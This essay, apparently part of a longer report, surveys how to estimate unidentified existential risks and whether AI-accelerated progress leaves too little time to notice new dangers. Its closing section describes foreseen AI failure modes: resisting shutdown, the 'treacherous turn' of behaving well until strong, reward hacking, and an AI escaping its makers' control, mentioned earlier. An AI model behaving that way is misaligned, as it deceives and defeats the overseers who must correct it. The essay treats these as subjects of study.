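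The other way starts from the apparent absence of alien civilisations. Perhaps we see none because intelligent species nearly always destroy themselves before they spread through the galaxy. Pamlin and Armstrong cite a 2013 paper which showed that a spacefaring civilisation could cross between galaxies fairly easily. This makes the absence harder to explain, and self-destruction somewhat more likely. Stafforini, crediting Katja Grace and Greg Lewis, adds that an AI which escaped its makers' control cannot be the explanation, because it could spread through the galaxy itself and we would have the same reason to expect to see it. If civilisations do destroy themselves, the cause is probably something else, possibly something not on the list. But life may simply be very rare, in which case the absence of aliens is no evidence of how civilisations end. Pamlin and Armstrong call methods of this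 kind very speculative.

### Do newer dangers look worse?

Dickens uses a pattern in Ord's table to argue that people may be underestimating unknown risks. Ord gives tiny probabilities to the natural risks that humanity has always faced. He puts nuclear war and climate change, which arrived in the twentieth century, at 1 in 1,000 each. Engineered pandemics and AI, which depend mostly on future technology, are at 1 in 30 and 1 in 10. If the pattern continues, the dangers people have yet to discover will be worse still. Dickens finds this argument compelling but is no more than 50% confident that it is correct.

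The pattern comes from Ord's estimates alone, so it cannot be independent evidence that his estimate for unknown risks should be higher. It also depends on how one dates a discovery. By Ord's account, scientists were seriously discussing AI and its risks in the 1950s, while climate change became widely recognised as a risk only in the 1980s. Climate change is therefore the more recent discovery, yet Ord gives it a hundredth of the probability he gives AI. The pattern is stronger if the dangers are ordered by when they become possible, and it then has a plausible cause, since later technologies give people more power to do harm.

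Dickens considers the objection that new risks look worse only because people understand them poorly. Humanity's long survival has lowered estimates of the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids, but nobody can make a similar correction for a technology that does not exist yet.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose twenty speculative dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and early estimates can be up to 100 times too high or too low. A few of the estimates will be near 1 in 100. Those dangers will attract books and research money, while hardly anyone will hear about the ones estimated at near 1 in a million. Later research will tend to lower the alarming estimates, as it did for asteroids.

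Dickens replies that most of human history is a poor guide to a civilisation with today's technology, and that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. That is a fair defence of the estimate for nuclear war, but it gives less support to estimates for technologies with no record. MichaelA adds that some early fears about nuclear weapons concerned mechanisms that turned out to be harmless. If humanity gets through several decades of advanced AI and biotechnology, people will have good reason to lower their estimates for later technologies too, but they do not have that evidence yet.

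Another objection is that few risks may be truly unknown, because the known categories are so broad. Stefan Schubert suggests this in a comment, but allows that a category such as AI may contain unknown ways to cause a catastrophe. Dickens tried to list every category and gave up after about a dozen. One was extinction through "global loss of motivation to reproduce", a broad category that gives little idea of what might cause such a loss or how likely it is.

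When a list of risks uses broad categories, the probability left for "something not on the list" is lower, but nobody is necessarily safer. The discovery of nuclear winter, for example, should have raised estimates of the risk from nuclear war, but it would have left this catch-all figure unchanged. The meaning of a catch-all estimate therefore depends on whether it includes unknown mechanisms within known categories.

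The only objection Dickens finds compelling is that superintelligent AI matters more than any unknown risk could, because it may determine who controls the future. A friendly superintelligence might also remove most of the other risks. Dickens is still unsure, because future technology might create dangers that a superintelligence could neither foresee nor prevent.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution.

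Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Science students everywhere would soon have been able to destroy a city. A government could have banned physics research or tried to confiscate all the glass, but somebody would have kept some.

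The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone strongly opposes.
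- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national interests are at stake.
- People have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He sets this threshold far below existential catastrophe because he wants to know when the danger would justify much stronger policing and global governance, and a disaster could justify them without killing everyone. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

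A black ball can be a risk that people have already identified. One of Bostrom's main examples is do-it-yourself biology that would let anyone with basic training kill millions, and biologists already worry about that. He also describes technologies that reward whoever attacks first, and profitable processes whose side effects add up to a global disaster. The type closest to an unidentified risk is a technology whose hidden danger leads its inventors to devastate civilisation by accident.

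The urn comparison leaves out two things that would make the future safer than blind drawing suggests. A new invention can make later ones less dangerous, as when better vaccines make a future engineered virus less deadly. People can also sometimes recognise a danger before they create it, as the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria did. But the comparison also leaves out the ways inventions can make each other more dangerous.

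### What a harmless record implies

In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) examined how to quantify the risk in Bostrom's urn. The simplest version of the problem needs only a little arithmetic.

Suppose every draw has the same unknown chance of being black. Suppose also that, before the first draw, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. After n harmless draws, the chance that the next draw is harmless too is (n+1)/(n+2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. If that draw is harmless, the chance for the one after it is (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for m draws, nearly everything cancels:

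Chance that the next m draws are all harmless = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Chance of at least one black ball = m/(n+m+1)

After 1,000 harmless draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next 100 is 100/1,101, or about 9%.

This looks precise, but nobody knows what should count as a draw. A forum post, *a toy model for technological existential risk*, applies the formula to the coming century in four ways:

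| What counts as one draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year in the last 250 years | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| A billion dollars of economic output, since 1750 | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

All four rows use the same fact, that no invention has destroyed humanity. When the numbers are large, the answer depends almost entirely on the ratio of future draws to past ones. If the coming century contains about ten times as much invention as all the time since 1750, as the last row implies, then a harmless past is very little reassurance. The post concludes only this, and warns against taking the percentages literally.

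The uniform prior is just as questionable. It implies a 50% chance that the first invention, perhaps a stone tool, will destroy humanity. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 1. After 1,000 harmless draws, it lowers the chance that one of the next 100 will destroy humanity from 9% to 4.7%.

A reader commenting on the toy model objected that Laplace's rule excludes the possibility of an urn without black balls. Allowing for one can greatly lower the estimated risk. Suppose someone starts out thinking two cases equally likely: an urn with no black balls and an urn described by the uniform prior. A run of 1,000 harmless draws is certain from the first urn but has a 1 in 1,001 chance from the second. After such a run, the person should be nearly sure that there are no black balls, and the chance of drawing one in the next 100 draws falls to about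 1 in 11,000.

Suppose instead that the second urn yields a black ball once in every 1,000 draws on average. It would produce 1,000 harmless draws in a row 37% of the time, so the run is weaker evidence against it. The chance of a black ball in the next 100 draws is 2.6%. The record is the same in every version, but the results range from about 9% down to about 0.01%. Nobody can choose among them by examining the record more closely, because the differences come from what people assumed before they looked at it.

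The formula also treats all draws alike. Pottery counts as much as gene editing, though it is much weaker evidence of what the next biological technique might do. Counting only recent technologies avoids this problem but leaves a short record. If the count starts with the first atomic bombs in 1945, there have been 81 harmless years, and the formula gives a 55% chance of a black ball in the next hundred years. That figure is not a reliable estimate, but it shows that 81 harmless years are weak evidence of safety.

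### Only survivors can look back

So far these calculations have treated survival as ordinary evidence, but if humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be here to record it.

If 1,024 planets each had a civilisation with an even chance of destroying itself every century, about one would be left after ten centuries. Its historians would find no fatal invention in a thousand years of records, just as historians on a perfectly safe planet would. If they treated each century as a draw and applied Laplace's rule, they would estimate a 1 in 12 chance of disaster in the next century, when the real chance is 1 in 2. A reader who commented on this toy model compares it to a magician who guesses which card you picked, a trick that fails 51 times out of 52 but impresses anyone who sees it work.

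People disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. On one view, survival is no evidence of safety, because anyone who can ask the question has survived, however dangerous their world is. On another view, it is still evidence, because dangerous worlds contain far fewer survivors. If there were also 1,024 perfectly safe planets, all of them would still have historians after ten centuries, but only one of the dangerous planets would. A historian who did not know which group their planet belonged to should conclude that it was very probably a safe one.

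That bet is sound if both kinds of planet exist, but it is harder to justify if there is only one planet and we don't know which kind it is. Then the argument requires people to think of themselves as randomly selected from everyone who might have existed, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. It seems safest to give humanity's record some weight, but less than the formula does.

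Some evidence about known dangers depends less on our having survived them. The Moon's craters show how often large objects strike this part of the solar system, and they would be there even if humanity had died out. Close calls also provide evidence. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Dickens finds it plausible that the incident had about an 80% chance of leading to nuclear war. That figure is a guess, but the incident still shows that the risk was substantial, even though no war followed.

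Neither method works well for an unidentified danger. Researchers can't count its traces without knowing what to look for, and someone who lived through a close call would probably not recognise it as one. The problem is less serious for smaller disasters. An invention that killed 15% of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but billions of people would survive to write about it. The absence of any such event is therefore better evidence about the risk of devastation than about the risk of extinction.

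### Why "other" gets too little

There are also reasons to think that people set catch-all probabilities too low. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed participants a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. Participants estimated what share of such failures each cause accounted for. The full tree listed the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, followed by "all other problems". Some participants saw a shorter tree that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism.

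People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8%. In the shorter tree, this category also had to cover the three missing causes, so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Most of the missing causes' share went to the causes still on the list, and the battery's share alone rose from 26% to 43%. Professional car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

Later researchers found the effect again but disagreed about its cause. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo, who reported it in 1988 among managers in the hospitality industry, attributed it mainly to availability, the tendency to neglect causes that do not come easily to mind. In the same year, Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that people partly redefine the categories. Someone who does not see the starting system on the list might reasonably count some of its faults under the battery. If they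 are right, part of the apparent error comes from sorting the same causes differently.

The same thing could easily happen with existential risks, where the missing causes, unlike a faulty ignition, are ones nobody can recall. Yet the experiment does not show that the total risk is higher than people think. The car had already failed to start, so the shares had to add up to 100%, and people who gave too little to "other" had to give too much to the named causes. Estimates of existential risk have no fixed total, but a person who gives too little to unknown dangers may also be giving too much to nuclear war or AI, and the two errors could cancel out.

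### When the safety argument is wrong

Catch-all probabilities can also be too low because people trust their own reasoning too much. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory behind the argument might be wrong, the model might not fit the problem, or someone might have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then the full probability is:

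P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and the disaster would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first term of the sum is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result.

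Ord and his co-authors test the idea on risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Pamlin and Armstrong apply similar reasoning to unknown consequences in general. They say that when experts give a speculative danger a tiny probability, most of the real risk comes from the chance that the experts' view of the world is wrong.

The formula's weak point is that someone has to guess P(X|not A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is wrong. A bridge isn't likely to fall just because a proof of its safety is flawed. If the disaster is just as improbable when the argument fails, the flaw adds no risk. The formula is therefore a reason to distrust very small probabilities, but it doesn't show how large the true ones are.

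A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose two independent arguments support the one-in-a-billion figure, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound. The chance that both are unsound is one in a million. If the disaster then has a one-in-a-thousand chance, as before, the total risk is about two in a billion, close to the original figure. Two calculations that rely on the same theory are not independent, because both fail if the theory is wrong.

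The same reasoning applies to a list of dangers. Let A mean that the list is complete, and let X be a catastrophe from something missing. If the list is complete, X cannot happen, so only the second part of the formula matters. Someone who thinks the list has a 90% chance of being incomplete, and accepts Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for X, must believe that whatever is missing has only a 1 in 900 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 would require a 1 in 27 chance. Ord and Pamlin and Armstrong can all agree that the list is almost certainly incomplete. They disagree about how likely the missing dangers are to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has data on that.

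### What insurers charged for the unknown

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their prices are a useful test of how well careful people handle dangers they have not considered. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines four kinds of catastrophe insurance. Its author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so there is some reason to be cautious about the favourable findings, but little reason to doubt the failures it reports.

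A 1981 study calculated from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor). An official safety study in 1975 had put the figure at 1 in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. The official analysis was far more detailed, but its estimate was about fifty times lower than the insurers', the kind of error that Ord and his co-authors warn about. Both estimates, however, were for a known danger.

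Before September 2001, by contrast, insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had caused losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In effect, they charged nothing for the risk of a much larger attack. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, O'Hare Airport in Chicago had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The new price may not have matched the risk either, because insurers had lost much of their capital and were reluctant to take on more risk.

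Insurers that had left pandemics out of their models were unprepared for COVID-19. Many believed that their business interruption policies excluded pandemics, and then lost in court. Cyber insurers stayed profitable in 2017 despite the NotPetya attack, which cost the industry about $3 billion, but they had unexpected losses in 2020 and 2021, when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work.

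Four kinds of insurance are too few to show how often such surprises happen, especially since two of the cases are famous because they went badly. Governments and financial markets did not foresee the attacks or the long lockdowns either. But the insurers made a mistake similar to the one in the fault-tree experiment. They judged the dangers in their models reasonably well and gave almost no weight to dangers outside them.

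Insurers protect themselves against errors in their estimates. Nuclear and cyber policies cap what the insurer will pay, which protects the company even from a disaster that nobody there had imagined. After 2001, insurers could also raise their prices and rebuild their capital. Neither method would help after an existential catastrophe, so nobody could use experience to correct a catch-all probability that was too low.

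## Does faster technological progress leave too little time to notice dangers?

In the historical cases, societies took roughly 60 to 120 years after first using a technology to protect themselves against its dangers. If AI speeds up the development of other technologies, their dangers may arrive sooner, while recognizing and protecting against them may take nearly as long as before. In this argument, the danger comes from those technologies, not from AI itself.

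### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year on current trends, a growth rate about 600 times the human one. Computing power for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each year better methods let the same computing power do about ten times as much work.

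The difference in growth rates matters little while AI does only a small share of research. Once AI does as much research as humans do, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and could reach it within one.

Progress would grow more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries tend to come first and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Given both effects, they calculate that fitting a century of progress at the recent rate into a decade would take a 600-fold rise in total research effort, which means nearly doubling it every year. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, because laboratories, experiments and clinical trials would slow research. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after matching the human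 effort. Over a decade it grows about ten million-fold, a thousand times more than they think necessary.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not, with or without an intelligence explosion, unless people agree to slow down. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI capability once AI does most of the research that improves AI. They put the chance that better software alone would lead to accelerating progress at roughly even.

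The allowance for physical work is the weakest step, since nobody has measured how large it should be. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress, and a huge amount of thinking could lead to better experiments and get more out of old data.

That is a good reply about progress in general but less reassuring about danger, because some of the slowest research is the kind that reveals harm. Mesothelioma takes decades to appear, so no amount of thinking would have revealed it sooner in asbestos workers, though animal tests might have given an earlier hint.

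The premise that AI can do research looks stronger in late 2026 than it did when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. AI has found flaws in the Linux kernel. The economist Li Gan used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code for *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of how to pace AI development. Gan directed the work and checked the results. Both examples come from software and mathematics, where MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the quickest gains.

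Neither example measures how much sooner whole technologies are arriving. In February 2026, Nielsen saw "very early signs" that science and technology in general were accelerating. A tenfold acceleration would also have to occur in factories, hospitals and power stations, where research is only part of the work.

### The last century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining that everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 took place in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother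 Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

Faster technological progress would leave less time to notice the dangers of each advance, because people would still think, learn and negotiate at the same speed, and many institutions keep to fixed timetables. This would not be a problem if everything sped up equally, including thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century in which technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

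MacAskill and Moorhouse add that many of the century's major challenges were "not even close to foreseeable" in 1925, even for someone trying hard. A committee listing the dangers of the compressed decade would have lacked the same science as one looking a full century ahead, and would have had a tenth of the time to correct its list. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their own list of future challenges is incomplete, and that most of what is coming might be technologies nobody has imagined.

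How faster progress affects our ability to recognize dangers depends on which sciences speed up. Scientists described nuclear winter 37 years after Hiroshima. If all progress had been ten times faster, they would have done so in under four years. But if bombs had arrived ten times faster while climate science kept its original pace, the world's nuclear arsenals would have peaked around 1931, about half a century before scientists described nuclear winter in the early 1980s.

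### How the margin disappears

A simple model separates the processes that might speed up. All its numbers are invented. A technology becomes dangerous at scale 60 years after its first use. The recognition lag is 40 years and the response lag is 15, so protection is ready after 55 years, with five to spare:

Margin = time until the danger − recognition lag − response lag

| What speeds up | Danger arrives after | Recognition lag | Response lag | Margin |
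|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 years | 40 years | 15 years | 5 years to spare |
| Spread tenfold, recognition twofold | 6 years | 20 years | 15 years | 29 years late |
| Spread and recognition tenfold | 6 years | 4 years | 15 years | 13 years late |
| Spread, recognition and response tenfold | 6 years | 4 years | 1.5 years | 6 months to spare |

In the third row, recognition speeds up as much as the technology does, but protection is still 13 years late. Even instant recognition would leave it nine years late, because the response alone takes longer than the danger takes to arrive. A much smaller acceleration would still be enough to remove the margin. If the technology spreads a third faster and recognition speeds up to match, recognition takes 30 years and the response takes 15, so protection is ready only when the danger arrives, after 45 years.

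Early warning can make up for slow institutions, but only when somebody can describe the danger in advance. If experts recognise the danger ten years before anyone uses the technology, as biologists may have done with mirror bacteria, a 15-year response would end five years after first use. Even at the tenfold speed, that is one year before the danger arrives.

The model overstates the risk from dangers that build up through slow physical processes. CFCs took years to drift up to the stratosphere, and faster research would not have sped that up. On the other hand, the starting margin of five years is optimistic, since in the historical cases harm usually began well before protection. The model also covers only one technology, while regulators in a compressed decade would face many at once.

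When protection comes late, the chance of catastrophe depends on both the annual risk and the length of the delay. If an unprotected danger had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over 29 years would be about 3%. At 1% a year, it would be about 25%. Nobody knows the annual risk from a danger that hasn't been identified.

### Why protection may fall behind discovery

Nielsen argues that our ability to defend against threats does not automatically keep up with our discovery of them. One laboratory can discover a threat, but defending against it often requires a whole society to act together, which it can do only as fast as its institutions allow. Fires, he notes, are easy to start, but as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials, building rules and detection.

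Markets supply some of this safety without coordination. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, because a crash is immediate, obvious and very expensive for the companies. Nielsen thinks markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with cigarettes, or falls on people outside the transaction, as with air pollution. Unidentified dangers are even harder for markets to handle, because customers cannot demand protection from something they have never heard of.

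In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries most about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let an individual or small group do catastrophic damage. He expects superintelligence to hasten the discovery of such recipes. He admits that this expectation rests largely on intuition, and adds that physicists and chemists tend to have a stronger sense than economists of how much in nature may still be undiscovered. The claim is also hard to argue for in detail, because if people can already describe a route to disaster, finding it did not require a superintelligence.

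There is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this worry. Nielsen points out that violence between people has declined over the past four centuries, even as technology gave individuals more power to do harm. Laws, norms and cooperation improved enough to outweigh the new dangers. But that took centuries, so we can infer little from it about whether institutions could do the same in ten years.

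Part of this difficulty is that governance falls behind the spread of new technologies, which scholars of technology policy already called the "pacing problem" before the current AI boom. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give several reasons for it: developers know more about their products than regulators do, companies can pay higher salaries than governments, and industries lobby to keep rules that benefit them. Clarke and Whittlestone expect faster science to make the problem worse. As a historical example, they cite a cluster of deaths in late nineteenth-century New York after power lines spread through the city without regulation.

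Starting earlier would help, but regulators run into the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. This is why governments in the lag model cannot begin the 15-year response on the day a technology appears. They can fund monitoring or keep the technology easy to withdraw, but they cannot write specific rules against a harm that nobody has described.

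### The case for faster science

Scientists can respond to dangers as well as create them. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) collects evidence that researchers move quickly in a crisis. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received large budget increases in the 1980s, in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s, when the government feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of all new academic papers concerned COVID-19. Researchers also started more clinical trials for the disease than its death toll would normally predict.

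These cases suggest that the response lag can shrink greatly, at least for research. They are weaker evidence about how quickly people notice dangers, because people were already falling ill or had a specific threat in mind.

Clancy also asks whether speeding up science is worth the risk of engineered pandemics. He compares the health and income benefits of a year of science with the harm from dangerous biotechnology arriving a year sooner. Leaving extinction aside, he finds that the benefits outweigh the harm unless the new dangers raise annual deaths by more than roughly 0.13–0.15% of the population. The forecasts he uses are far lower, at 0.002% from superforecasters and 0.04% from specialists.

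The answer is much less clear when the risk of extinction is included, because the specialists think extinction is much more likely than the superforecasters do. By the specialists' estimates, pausing science for a year is better if humanity's long-term future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. The superforecasters' estimates raise that threshold to about 20,000 to 100,000 years.

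Clancy favours the superforecasters and estimates about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He multiplies three judgements:

- a 25% chance that the specialists are right about the danger;
- a 50% chance that the dangerous technology still depends on discoveries nobody has made, so that a pause could delay it;
- a 50% chance that faster science cannot hurry the world through the danger to safety.

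He finds only weak evidence that faster science meaningfully raises extinction risk, and recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. But he accepts that the losses in the unlucky 6% of cases could outweigh the gains in the rest. He does not calculate that balance because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience.

Weak evidence of a danger is not strong evidence of safety, and the study is narrower than the question here. It covers one identified danger, leaves out the risks of AI itself, and examines the effect of bringing science forward by a year rather than compressing a century of progress into a decade. One of its calculations also favours caution. To lower extinction risk overall, a programme that brought science forward by a year would have to cut annual extinction risk by about 2%. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality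 risk by only about 0.26%, though research on a frightening new threat might do better.

### When speed lowers the total risk

Economists have reached the more optimistic conclusion that faster progress can lower the total risk by shortening the time people spend in danger. Background risk adds up for as long as the dangerous situation lasts. Suppose humanity has to pass through a period with a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe before it reaches safety. If the period lasts 100 years, the total chance is about 9.5%. If technology advances ten times faster, so the period lasts ten years, the total chance is about 1%.

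In the first model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the hazard at any moment depends only on the level of technology. The chance of long-term survival is e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over all future time. Moving faster through each level leaves less time for the hazard to add up. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, so speed cannot reduce the chance of survival. If the hazard does fall towards zero, speed improves that chance. Stopping makes catastrophe certain in this model, because humanity would stay at a dangerous level until one occurred.

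The result requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen otherwise. Let t be time. Technology grows as (1+t)^k and makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve only with the calendar:

Hazard at time t = (1+t)^k × 1/(1+t)²

If k is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology accelerates so that k is 1.5, the total hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero. This case corresponds to the rows in the lag table where protection comes too late. The optimistic and pessimistic arguments are therefore compatible, and the dispute is largely about whether safety would keep up.

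Governments might reduce the danger by choosing which technologies to accelerate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering could reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that any separation of useful from harmful research would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even a separation lasting several years could be valuable if transformative AI is close.

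### Would a richer world buy more safety?

Growth may also lower risk by making people willing to pay more for safety. An extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, while a rich person has at least as much to lose by dying. Clancy cites a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones in which a society shifts its research from growth towards safety as it gets richer. Health has taken a rising share of research and of total spending, which fits the theory but could have other causes.

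Trammell and Aschenbrenner build the same idea into a second model. New technology always raises the hazard if policy stays the same, but a planner can lower it by giving up some consumption. People accept the danger while they are poor, but once they are rich enough to give up a large share of what they could consume, the hazard falls. Faster growth also brings this safer period sooner.

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value too slowly, the planner never spends enough on safety. The same property matters in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where extinction risk rises with consumption. If extra consumption loses value quickly (relative risk aversion above one), the planner accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI would speed up growth. If it loses value more slowly, the planner accepts much more risk for faster growth.

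According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model made consumption the cause of existential risk. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, he argued, so cutting consumption might do little to reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem because it has technology raise the hazard directly.

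The planner in the model knows how dangerous each technology is and how much a given sacrifice will improve safety, but a real government cannot pay to remove a danger it does not know about. In 1950, people could have afforded to replace CFCs in spray cans, but they knew of no reason to do so. A richer society could still pay for general protection, such as food stockpiles or more scientists monitoring the environment, so the effect does not disappear for unrecognised dangers, though it is weaker than for recognised ones.

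### When the speed itself is dangerous

A transition risk comes from making a change and does not depend on how long people wait first. Suppose a century's research includes 100 dangerous experiments, each with the same small, independent chance of disaster. Running ten a year for a decade is then exactly as risky as running one a year for a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that accelerating progress leaves the total risk unchanged if it only brings such experiments forward.

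The result is different if crowding makes each experiment more dangerous. Suppose the yearly risk rises with the square of the number of experiments. One experiment a year for 100 years then gives 100 units of risk. Ten a year for ten years gives 100 units every year, or 1,000 in all. Something like this could happen if scientists had no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, or if a few safety inspectors had to watch all ten. The economists agree that faster growth raises transition risk under this kind of assumption, in a passage from the newer version of the paper that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes.

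Even then, some progress is safer than none as long as some background risk exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and could easily be high. They give no figure that would show whether a century of progress in a decade exceeds that rate. Finding out would require knowing how quickly risk rises as advances crowd together, which nobody has measured for dangers still to be discovered.

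Slowing down helps only if safety research turns the extra time into protection. Gan examines this condition for the loss of human control over AI, where AI is the source of danger rather than an accelerator of other technologies. In his scenario, developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Doing safety research first, with a delay of up to a year, reduces this to 8% even at the lowest research productivity that allows the policy to meet its limits on both risk and delay. These figures are based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements.

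The researchers in that scenario know which danger they are working on. If no one had identified the danger, they would have to spend part of any extra time working out what to study, and a year's delay might pass without anyone asking the right question.

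## Which dangers of AI were foreseen, and which came as surprises?

People wrote about the dangers of AI long before anyone could build it, so AI is an unusually good test of how well people foresee risks. This section covers only dangers from AI itself, not from other technologies it may accelerate.

### Warnings that came before the machines

In 1863, Samuel Butler imagined machines gaining supremacy over people, based on little more than an analogy with Darwin's theory. Machines were improving far faster than animals ever had, so he expected them to become the superior species. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler in a 1951 lecture, arguing that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

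In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a learning machine might find strategies its programmers had not foreseen, and might act too fast for them to step in. He said they therefore had to be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought somebody would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

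Researchers later turned these worries into narrower predictions. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. In 2014 Bostrom described the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own ends once it is strong enough. In 2016 a group that included researchers from Google and OpenAI drew attention to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the job its designers wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups such failures under misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with what people want, even though its developers meant well.

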